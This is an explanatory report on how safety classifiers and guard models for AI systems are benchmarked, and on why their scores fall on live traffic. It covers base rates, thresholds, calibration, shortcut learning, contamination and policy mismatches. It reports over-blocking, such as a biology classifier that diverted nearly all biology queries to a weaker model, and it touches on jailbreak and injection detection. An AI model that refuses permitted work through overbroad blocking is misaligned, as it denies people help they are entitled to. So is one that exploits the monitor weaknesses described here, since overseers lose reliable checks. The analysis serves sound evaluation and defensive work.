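# Safety classifiers in benchmarks and in real use: why test results may not carry over to interactive applications

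## What is a safety classifier, and how is it usually tested?

A safety classifier is a model that decides whether a request to an AI system, or the system's output, is harmful enough to block, reroute or send to a human for review. It applies a stated policy, such as a company's rules on weapons, self-harm or sexual content. Most chat applications use safety classifiers, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI openness and safety. Social networks use similar models on posts. Developers mostly compare safety classifiers by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed, labelled sets of examples, but a good score does not guarantee good results in a live product.

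*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested how well general-purpose AI models could apply the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky to 4,000 of its posts, which the researchers had labelled by hand. It scored the models on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how much harm a classifier catches with how often its flags are right. Four leading models all scored 0.92 on 1,000 posts that Bluesky's own system had already flagged, but between 0.41 and 0.60 on 1,000 posts drawn at random from the whole network. On the random sample, Bluesky's live system, part automated and part human, flagged nothing by mistake but caught only 12% of the harmful posts.

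Only about 27 of those 1,000 random posts were harmful, so one more or one fewer would noticeably change the results. Rarity alone also lowers F1, but it can't explain the whole drop, because the share of harmful posts that the four models caught fell too, from at least 96% to at most 67%. Posts that a moderation system has already recognised are probably easier to catch.

Safety classifiers can also block harmless requests, and some users are affected much more than others. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average was of little use to biology students, because Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology queries at launch and hand them to a less capable model. The company had expected the false alarms and accepted them so it could release the model sooner, so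 they were not a testing failure. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's testing, with the largest improvement for everyday questions about things like symptoms and lab results.

### Three designs, and where they sit

The oldest of the common designs is a fine-tuned classifier for text or images. Developers take a pretrained network, replace its last layer with one that outputs a score for each category of harm, and train the result on labelled examples. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation model this way, starting from a lightweight GPT model and adding eight small output networks, one per category. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes an even lighter variant that Singapore's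 government runs. An existing embedding model turns the text into a list of numbers, and a small classifier uses them to score the text. The classifier handles about 15,000 tokens (word fragments) a second on one CPU, and most of the delay comes from the embedding step.

A guard model is a language model that runs separately from the model it protects. It receives the conversation and a list of harm categories, and generates its verdict as text. Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and adds a code for the category. Other guard models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, accept a written policy with each request, so an operator can change the rules without retraining the model. Supplying a policy doesn't always help, however. Majumdar and colleagues found that Llama Guard scored an F1 of 0.14 on the random Bluesky posts, compared with 0.44 for the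 general-purpose model it derives from, and that giving it Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap.

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the protected model's internal states as input. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a vector of numbers $h$ for every token. In the simplest kind of probe, developers learn a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ from labelled conversations, and the score is $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation because the protected model produces these vectors anyway. However, a probe requires access to the model's internals, and one trained on one model generally won't work on another.

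All three designs can check the request before the user gets an answer. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* points out that a product can often hide the delay from this check by running it alongside the main model, and that an early block saves the cost of generating the answer. But an innocent-looking request sometimes produces a harmful answer or image, so many products check the output too. Checking only the finished output makes the user wait, while checking it as it appears means judging a fragment. Probes suit checking during generation well because new internal states arrive with every token, whereas an ordinary guard model has to reread the growing text repeatedly.

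Systems differ in what they do after a classifier flags a request. Fable 5 sends most flagged requests to a weaker model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes similar rerouting for cybersecurity requests and warns that legitimate activity may occasionally trigger it. Rerouting also makes the main model harder to test. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 in June 2026 because its classifiers diverted or refused some of their test prompts.

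### What the scores mean

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, cut seven public benchmarks down to about 200 items each, roughly half of them harmful, and ran the same items through general-purpose models and guard models. Two of the general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-32B and gpt-5.4-mini, both judged about 86% of items correctly. Their errors ran in opposite directions. Applied to a set of 200 items, their average error rates give these counts:

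| | Qwen2.5-32B | gpt-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful items: flagged | 91 | 81 |
| 100 harmful items: missed | 9 | 19 |
| 100 harmless items: flagged | 19 | 10 |
| 100 harmless items: passed | 81 | 90 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 91% for Qwen and 81% for gpt-5.4-mini. The miss rate is the remainder, 9% and 19%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, 19% and 10%; some authors report its complement, specificity. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Qwen flagged 110 items, of which 91 were harmful, so its precision is 83%. For gpt-5.4-mini it is 81 out of 91, or 89%. Precision depends on the mix of items, and would be far lower for the same classifier if one item in a thousand were harmful instead of one in two.

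F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The F1 score is 0.87 for Qwen and 0.85 for gpt-5.4-mini. The two look nearly interchangeable by F1, yet one misses twice as much harm as the other, which raises almost twice as many false alarms. Hu's results also include extreme imbalances. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, and OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones.

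Many classifiers output a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which an item counts as flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so moving it only trades one kind of error for the other. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" in its biology classifier, a band of very probably harmless content that the classifier blocks anyway to reduce the amount of harmful content it misses. To shrink the margin without letting more harmful content through, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. Scores also can't safely be read as probabilities. All six general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison were overconfident, meaning their stated confidence was higher than their actual accuracy.

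AUC summarizes a classifier's performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, and it equals the chance that a randomly picked harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly picked harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives Llama Guard 4 an AUC of 0.913 on decomposition attacks, where a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, and 0.803 on injection, where an assistant acts on an instruction that its user never gave. Llama Guard's list of harm categories does not include injection. A product has to run at a particular threshold, so even a high AUC doesn't show how many errors of each kind its users will meet.

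### How a benchmark comes together

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) followed all the usual steps in *ToxicChat*. They took a random sample of prompts typed into a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna during two weeks in spring 2023. They removed noise, personal information and the few non-English prompts, and kept only the first message of each conversation. Four researchers labelled prompts as toxic or not, after a trial round of 720 prompts in which they agreed 96% of the time. To save work, they accepted as harmless any prompt that got a very low score from Perspective, an existing toxicity detector. In the trial, this would have missed 1 of 48 toxic prompts. The finished set holds 10,166 prompts, 7.1% of them toxic. The researchers split it randomly into two halves, one for training classifiers and one for testing them.

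The split keeps a classifier from scoring well by memorizing examples. It works only if nobody trains on the test part, and public datasets often end up in the training data of later models. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a new guard model, flags a competing NVIDIA model for such leakage on the Aegis-2.0 benchmark and reports some overlap for its own model too. Even without leakage, a random split does little to test a classifier under distribution shift, the difference between the data it was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. Both halves of ToxicChat, for example, come from the same website in the same two weeks, so the test half contains almost none.

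Many benchmarks reuse older ones. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) compared 14 models on 79,331 English prompts pooled from four public datasets, with 54.7% of the prompts harmful. All the harmless prompts come from one dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, in which they counted any prompt with a Perspective score above 0.5 as harmful. Raising that cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the F1 score of Alibaba's Qwen Guard from 0.82 to 0.49. The model's answers stay the same, but the labels change, and the harmful share of the set drops from 91% to 24%.

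Qwen Guard can also answer "controversial". Harsh and colleagues count this as harmful, which gives the model a recall of 84% and ranks it first. Had they counted it as safe, its recall would have been 47% and it would have ranked tenth. The AUC figures in the same comparison match the average of each model's recall and specificity. This is what AUC equals when a model gives only yes-or-no verdicts, so the figures don't measure performance at other thresholds.

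The Artificial Analysis comparison is fairly typical of current practice. The company made it with NVIDIA, which also makes several of the models tested. Each classifier judged the same 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest, which mixes synthetic and human-written examples, and 450 from XSTest, a hand-built set with many harmless prompts that contain alarming words. The headline figure averages F1 over the three sets with equal weight, so XSTest's 450 prompts count as much as ToxicChat's 5,083. The testers measured speed separately, one request at a time, so the results are a poor guide to delays on a busy server. They did not score any responses, but other benchmarks do. *TRACE* (2026), for example, compares 18 guard models on prompts, on the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and on final responses.

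### What a published result holds fixed

Researchers have doubted such results since the first attempts to moderate large language model traffic. In 2022, Markov and colleagues reported that classifiers trained on public datasets did poorly on OpenAI's production traffic. For self-harm, adding labelled production samples to a training set of public and synthetic text raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.09 to 0.62. A year later, Lin and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation tool caught 11.7% of the toxic prompts in the ToxicChat test data and Perspective caught 2.7%, while a small model trained on ToxicChat caught 69%.

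A typical published score depends on six conditions that the testers settle in advance. An interactive application can change every one of them.

1. The source of the prompts. A benchmark draws on a few collections, such as two weeks of visitors to one demo site. A live product gets whoever turns up, with whatever they want that month.
2. The share that is harmful. It is about half in Safety-Flag and 7% in ToxicChat. In OpenAI's sample of user prompts from 2022, self-harm appeared in 0.04%.
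3. The policy behind the labels. Each operator has its own rules and revises them, as Anthropic did within two months of launching Fable 5.
4. The length of the input. Benchmark items are often single messages, while a conversation can run to hundreds of turns.
5. A complete text to judge. When a product shows its output as it is being generated, the classifier has to decide before the end exists.
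6. A user who does not react. A benchmark prompt stays the same whatever the verdict, but a person whose request gets blocked can reword it and try again.

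## How does the rarity of harmful requests change what a score means?

A benchmark fixes some conditions in advance, and the share of harmful items is the easiest of these to correct for. The correction takes only arithmetic if someone knows how rare harmful requests are in the product.

Let $p$ be the prevalence, meaning the share of items that are truly harmful. Let $r$ be the classifier's recall and $f$ its false positive rate. Out of all items, a share $rp$ is harmful and flagged, and a share $f(1-p)$ is harmless and flagged anyway. This gives:

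$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. On a test set that is half harmful, its precision is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.005), or about 99%, and its F1 is about 0.97. In a million messages of which 100 are harmful, it catches 95 of the harmful ones but also flags 1% of the other 999,900, producing 9,999 false alarms. Its precision is then 95 out of 10,094, or 0.94%, and its F1 is about 0.02, although it is exactly as good at telling harmful messages from harmless ones as it was on the test set.

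Security researchers call the failure to account for how rare attacks are the base-rate fallacy. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces the argument in that field to Stefan Axelsson, who wrote in 2000 that a system for detecting intruders needs a low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Erbacher adds that it is still unclear how low is low enough. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, give a hypothetical example of fraud in voice and video calls. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and disturbs 1% of honest calls has a precision of 47.6% if one call in 100 is an attack. Precision falls to 8.3% if one call in 1,000 is an attack, and to 0.9% if one in 10,000 is.

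### How rare is harm in practice?

The example's rate of one in 10,000 is close to published estimates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, or one in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure is 0.03% for signs of unusual emotional attachment to the chatbot and 0.05% for suicidal thoughts or intent. People in distress are not misusing the product, but the rarity of their messages affects a classifier's results in the same way. The table assumes 95% recall throughout.

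| | Prevalence | Precision if $f$ = 1% | Precision if $f$ = 0.1% | $f$ needed for a precision of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-harmful test set | 50% | 99% | 99.9% | 95% |
| ToxicChat | 7.1% | 88% | 99% | 7.3% |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 4.5% | 32% | 0.048% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.03% | 2.8% | 22% | 0.029% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 0.0095% |

Even ToxicChat, which comes from real users, is a much easier setting than ChatGPT on this measure.

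OpenAI calls these estimates initial and warns that small differences in method can change them a lot. Counting rare events with a classifier has the same problem the formula describes. If the true rate is 0.01%, a false positive rate of 0.01% would roughly double the count.

The 1% column may also be too pessimistic. Test builders often pick harmless items because they are tricky, such as the XSTest prompts that contain alarming words, while many live messages ask for help with an email or a line of code. A classifier may wrongly flag far fewer than 1% of these everyday messages. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend that testers measure false alarms on a product's ordinary traffic, or adjust for the difference, before they calculate precision. This advice is sound but hard to follow when the false-alarm rate is tiny.

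### How many harmless items does a test need?

For precision to reach one half in the example, the classifier can raise at most 95 false alarms, the same as the number of harmful messages it catches. Its false positive rate can therefore be at most 95 / 999,900, or about 0.0095%, which is one mistake in roughly 10,500 harmless messages.

The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, gives the size of test needed to confirm this. If a classifier makes no mistakes on $n$ harmless items, its true false positive rate is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. This is because a classifier with false positive rate $f$ makes no mistakes on $n$ harmless items with probability $(1-f)^n$, or roughly $e^{-fn}$, which falls to 5% when $fn$ is about 3. Showing that the rate is below 0.0095% therefore takes about 31,600 harmless items with no mistakes.

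The usual test sets are much smaller. The part of ToxicChat that Artificial Analysis used contains about 4,700 harmless prompts. A perfect record on them would only show that the false positive rate is below 0.064%, and at that rate precision in the example could be as low as 13%. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, so a perfect record is consistent with a rate of up to 1.2%. The classifier in the example, which raises 10,000 false alarms per million messages, would still get all 250 right about one time in twelve.

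The rule also assumes that later items come from the same source as the test items. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a case where this assumption failed. The researchers set an alert threshold for a text-similarity check on AI agents, and the check raised no alerts on 192 harmless calibration items. By the rule of three, its false positive rate should have been below 1.6%. When the researchers changed the request templates and source formats, the check flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from one model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from another (35.9%).

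### What can a high AUC hide?

AUC does not depend on how common harmful requests are. It is calculated from recall, which depends only on the harmful items, and the false positive rate, which depends only on the harmless ones, so adding more harmless messages of the same kind does not change it. This makes AUC convenient for comparing results from test sets with different proportions of harmful items.

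However, a product can use only the far left of the ROC curve, where false positives are rare. A classifier that catches nothing until its false positive rate reaches 1%, and everything from there on, has an AUC of 0.99 but is useless to an operator who can tolerate a rate of only 0.5%.

Real detectors come close to this. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that read a language model's internal signals, including a simple activation probe. The tests covered four models and twelve families of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. On Llama-2, a detector called MTK had an AUC of 0.942 for one of these families, yet it caught only 11% of the attacks at a threshold meant to give 5% false positives. The actual false positive rate was 5.4%. Loosening the threshold until that rate reached 7.6% would have caught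 every attack, because the missed attacks scored just below the original threshold.

At a target of 1% false positives, none of the internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the twelve families. AUC was a poor guide even to which detector caught more. On Llama-2, MTK averaged an AUC of 0.935 and caught 12.5% of attacks at the 1% setting. A much cruder check, which measures only how improbable a stretch of text looks, had an AUC of 0.574, barely better than guessing, but caught 17.1%. It does well on a few families with odd-looking text, which is easy to flag without also flagging ordinary requests. Even the 1% setting allows about a hundred times as many false alarms as would be acceptable in the example.

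### Why does a threshold give different results on new data?

Developers typically set a threshold by running the classifier on a collection of harmless items and choosing a cut-off that, say, 5% of the scores exceed. That 5% is specific to the collection, so if harmless messages in the product tend to score higher, a larger share of them will exceed the cut-off.

Tehabsim and colleagues measured this by setting thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. MTK then flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from ToxicChat, depending on the model. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, the false positive rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. With so few calibration prompts, chance alone could push the rate to about 9%, but most of the results were above that too.

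Setting the threshold on real prompts brought MTK's false positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but the average share of attacks it caught on Llama-2 fell from 96.5% to 57%. Much of the original detection rate had come from a threshold that was too low for real users.

A threshold can also be too high for new material. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on cases that either followed or broke written rules, such as data protection law. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard separated the two kinds of case well, with an AUC of 0.908, but its F1 at its default threshold was 0.158. Resetting the threshold with a handful of labelled examples raised the F1 to 0.804.

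Some operators want to automatically block requests that the classifier scores as almost certainly harmful, let through those that are clearly harmless, and send the rest to a person. This requires calibrated scores, meaning that of the requests scored as 90% likely to be harmful, 90% are. Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping verdicts by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

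*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) found that this gap was 2 to 9 percentage points for a small version of Qwen3Guard on standard prompts and responses. The gap was 39 to 49 points on formats the model had not been trained for, such as logs of an AI agent's actions. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reported a similar spread for the first Llama Guard, from 10.5% to 49.4%, depending on which model had written the responses. Pham and colleagues point out that a guard with high confidence in wrong verdicts lets harm through without review, while one with low confidence in correct verdicts sends reviewers too many cases.

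Even a perfectly calibrated classifier is calibrated for only one prevalence of harmful messages. On a test set that is half harmful, a calibrated score of 90% means that nine harmful messages get this score for every harmless one. Real traffic might contain one harmful message for every 9,999 harmless ones. If each kind of message still scores as it did before, nine harmful messages now get this score for every 9,999 harmless ones, so the true chance of harm is about 0.09%.

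### How do errors add up over a conversation?

A chat product checks every message, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the conversation. If the false positive rate is 0.1% per message and errors are independent, the classifier will interrupt $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or 4.9%, of harmless 50-message conversations. At a rate of 1% per message, it would interrupt 39%.

Errors within one conversation are rarely independent, because the topic and the user's way of writing stay much the same, and a guard model that rereads the whole conversation at each turn reprocesses any suspicious sentence. Correlation doesn't change the average number of false alarms, which is 0.05 per conversation at a rate of 0.1%, but it concentrates them in fewer conversations. If false alarms come in runs of five, they affect 1% of conversations. If the classifier flags either every message in a conversation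 or none, they affect only 0.1%, but those users can't use the product at all. The biology students who lost access to Fable 5's full abilities were in roughly this position.

Correlation between errors matters for misses too. If a classifier has 95% recall and its errors are independent, it would miss all three of a user's harmful messages about once in 8,000 attempts. But if it doesn't recognise that kind of request, checking the second and third messages adds no protection.

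Repeated checks also lower precision when the operator acts on users rather than individual messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose each user sends 50 messages a week, and the classifier has a false positive rate of 0.1% per message with independent errors. Even if it flagged every user who showed these signs, they would make up only about 1.4% of the users flagged at least once, whereas 8.7% of flagged messages would be correct.

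### When is low precision acceptable?

Low precision can be acceptable. At 0.94% precision, the operator accepts about 105 false alarms for each harmful message caught. That is worthwhile if catching a harmful message does more than 105 times as much good as a false alarm does harm. Both amounts depend on what happens after a message is flagged. Ho and colleagues compare calling someone back before a large money transfer, which can justify many false alarms, with blocking routine calls, which can't.

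The case for high recall is strongest in crisis detection. Anthropic runs a classifier on its Claude.ai chat service that looks for signs of suicidal thinking and also flags fiction about suicide or self-harm. When it flags a conversation, a banner directs the user to helplines. The banner barely inconveniences a novelist who doesn't need it and may greatly help a person in danger. OpenAI likewise says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall, much as a good test for a rare disease can flag more healthy people than sick ones. For rare high-risk conversations, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes responses short of ending the chat, such as calming the exchange, withholding harmful details or suggesting something safer.

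Human review is another mild consequence, at least for the user. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious computer commands that produced far more false positives than its developers had expected. They preferred having analysts review the alerts to risking a missed attack, but they also expected the false alerts to obscure the real ones, which considerably weakens their case. In the example, reviewing 10,094 flags at one minute each would take 168 hours per million messages, and reviewers would spend nearly all of that time reading harmless private conversations.

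Review by people is also too slow when a user is waiting for an answer. An operator can instead send flagged messages, among which harm is much less rare, to a second, more thorough classifier. If the second classifier also had a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, and its errors were independent of the first one's, it would flag 90 of the 95 harmful messages and only 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones. Precision would rise from under 1% to 47%. Two classifiers trained on similar data tend to misclassify the same messages, though, so the real gain is likely to be smaller.

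## Why do scores fall on data from new sources?

The calculations above treat recall and the false positive rate as fixed, but both can get much worse on data from a source the developers didn't train on, even if the share of harmful items stays the same. The classifier may have learned the quirks of its training data instead of what makes a request harmful, or its training data may have included the old test items. The new source may also label its items by different rules.

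### Shortcut learning

Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Shortcuts are easy to learn from safety data because many collections contain only harmful or only harmless items. Suppose all the harmless items in a training set are office emails and all the harmful ones are role-play prompts. A classifier can get nearly everything right by telling emails from role-play. Its test score won't show this if the test items come from the same two collections.

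Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed this happening in activation probes in *False Sense of Security*. They trained 14 probes on seven language models. Each probe was trained to distinguish the harmless instructions in the Alpaca collection from one of two sets of harmful questions. Every probe was at least 98.8% accurate on unseen items from the same sources, but the probes caught between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from two other collections, AdvBench and HarmBench.

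To find out what such probes learn, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping their grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B trained on AdvBench was 99.5% accurate on the original data but classified only 20.6% of the rewritten requests as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions so that they no longer followed AdvBench's sentence patterns, the figure rose to 96.0%, which shows that the probe had mostly learned how AdvBench phrases its requests. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, also exceeded 95% accuracy on most of the original combinations of datasets.

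These probes are close to a worst case. Each was trained on one harmful and one harmless collection, so its training data included few harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones. More varied training data should help, and a larger experiment measures how much of the problem remains.

### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. They include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and instructions hidden in emails or tool results, along with harmless material such as the Enron company's email archive. Fomin tested probes with a method from research on domain generalization, the study of how models cope with unfamiliar kinds of data:

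1. Run every prompt through a language model and save the internal state at the last token of the user's message.
2. Set one dataset aside completely.
3. Train a probe on all the others.
4. Score every item in the dataset that was set aside.
5. Repeat until each dataset has had its turn, then pool the scores and calculate the AUC.

Fomin first merged two very similar datasets, so this took 17 rounds. The usual alternative, five-fold cross-validation, shuffles all the datasets together and splits them into five parts, using each part once as the test set. Every test set then contains items from sources that the probe was also trained on.

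| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, whole dataset held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

A fall from 0.996 to 0.912 means that a random harmful item scores below a random harmless one 8.8% of the time, up from 0.4%.

The results for individual datasets are more informative. Six of the datasets have official test sets, which let Fomin compare a probe trained on the same source with one that wasn't. The gap in accuracy ranged from 1.2 points on safeguard to 25.4 points on jayavibhav. On the Enron emails, which are ordinary office correspondence, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 82.6%. All of these emails are harmless, so every error was a false positive, and the false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%.

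Fomin found an average accuracy gap of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain a real mixture of harmful and harmless items. The gap is therefore not limited to datasets with only one kind of label, which could exaggerate the problem because recognising the dataset is enough to predict the label. A badly placed threshold does not fully explain the gap either, since AUC within single held-out datasets went as low as 0.655.

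A probe's cross-validation score also doesn't predict where it will fail. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of malicious instructions hidden in tool results, though it hadn't been trained on any of them. The probe for Qwen-3.5-2B caught none, although both probes had near-perfect cross-validation scores.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing only approximates real use. Fomin points out that it understates the gap if the datasets were all made in similar ways, and can understate or overstate it if they don't resemble a product's traffic. It also doesn't measure how the classifier performs against attackers who adapt to it.

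### Do shortcuts explain the gap?

In Fomin's experiments, a classifier trained to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. Its input came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. With the raw internal states as input, accuracy was 89.1%. A probe, which is a classifier trained on a model's internal states, could therefore learn to recognise datasets instead of harm.

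To see whether probes use this information, Fomin measured how much each feature's weight depends on a single dataset. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in a probe trained on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight when dataset $i$ is left out, the feature's retention is:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.2 when one dataset is missing has a retention of at most 0.1. Fomin counted features with a retention of 0.5 or less as shortcuts. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 28% were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the Llama figure from 14% to 56%.

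However, removing the 14 shortcut features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The experiment by Wang and colleagues is better evidence of cause, since it changed phrasing and content separately, but its training data was much simpler.

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies. One trains the probe so that a second model cannot tell from the probe's internal features which dataset an item came from. Four give more weight to small datasets or to rare kinds of attack, or balance the harmful and harmless examples. Of the other two, one deletes shortcut features and the other removes dataset information directly. The effects of the seven remedies on held-out performance ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7.

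The worst result came from removing the 16 directions in the internal states that best identify the dataset. Detection improved by 21.4 points on one collection of email attacks but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Information that identifies a dataset apparently overlaps with information that identifies an attack, so a developer can't simply remove the first without losing some of the second.

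A follow-up, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), had more success by changing what the probe reads. It adds a short instruction after the user's message that asks the model to classify the message. The probe reads the model's internal state at the end of this instruction, and the system discards the instruction before the model answers. Across nine held-out datasets, this raised AUC by an average of 3.8 points on a Llama model, 3.2 on a Gemma model and 0.6 on a Qwen model whose probe already did well. On Llama and Gemma, asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign", so the benefit seems to come mostly from asking for a classification at all. David and Fomin present the method as an improvement but don't claim that it closes the gap.

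### Had the models already seen the test?

Test items can leak into training data, which is called contamination, and developers sometimes disclose it. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) reports that the training data for the guard model it describes include the XSTest benchmark. The researchers use other datasets to test the model on unfamiliar data, but XSTest is no longer a fair test of it. When developers don't publish their training data, outsiders have to look for indirect signs of contamination.

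Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but fell to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 lost only 6.5 percentage points. Young suggests that models may have overfitted to public benchmarks or been trained on them, and recommends judging guard models mainly by how well they generalize.

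The two groups of prompts are hard to compare, though. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, against only 10 of the 145 new ones. A classifier that flagged everything would have scored 62% on the public prompts and 93% on the new ones. Young also reports each model's accuracy on all harmful and all harmless prompts, which is enough to work out roughly what share of the harmful prompts it caught in each group:

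| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The ranges cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts, from none judged correctly to all ten. Llama Guard 3's score appears to drop 26 points, but its recall hardly changed. It passes most prompts, harmful or harmless, which raises its score only where many prompts are harmless. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard did catch a much smaller share of the harmful prompts in the new data. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, much too small to explain their decline.

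Scores may have fallen because of contamination or because the new prompts were harder. Young wrote the new prompts to sound like plausible professional requests, whereas many of the public ones are openly harmful. A model that had never seen any of the prompts would probably also do worse on the new ones, and Young acknowledges that the results can't prove contamination. To separate the two causes, a tester would need new prompts that are as difficult as the public ones and include the same share of harmless requests.

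Granite Guardian's small drop in score is also weak evidence in its favor, because its score was already below the 62% it would have gotten by flagging everything. Many of its errors were apparently replies without a usable verdict, including some in which the model answered the prompt instead of judging it.

Some of the labels are also open to dispute. One of Young's examples of a new prompt is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access). Many companies would want their assistant to answer that question.

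### When two datasets follow different rules

A classifier can lose points on a new dataset because the people who labelled it were applying another policy. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard makes this easy to see, because its "controversial" verdict, which decided its rank in Harsh and colleagues' comparison, covers items whose status depends on the operator's rules. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the 8B model's F1 both ways on seven sets of English prompts:

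| "Controversial" counts as | ToxicChat | OpenAI's moderation set | Aegis | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0.914 | 0.862 |
| Safe | 0.828 | 0.813 | 0.760 | 0.863 |
| Whichever scores higher | 0.828 | 0.813 | 0.914 | 0.900 |

The model's answers are the same in every row. Aegis has a strict policy and the other two sets shown have more permissive ones, so no single setting suits all three. The report's headline average of 0.900 uses the better setting for each benchmark. With one setting throughout, the model would score slightly below PolyGuard, a competitor that averages 0.870. An operator who knows its own policy can reasonably choose a setting, but it should do so before the test.

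The Qwen team found that datasets disagree more about prompts than about responses. Its explanation is that some dataset makers let borderline prompts through and trust the model to answer them safely, while others prefer to block them at the start.

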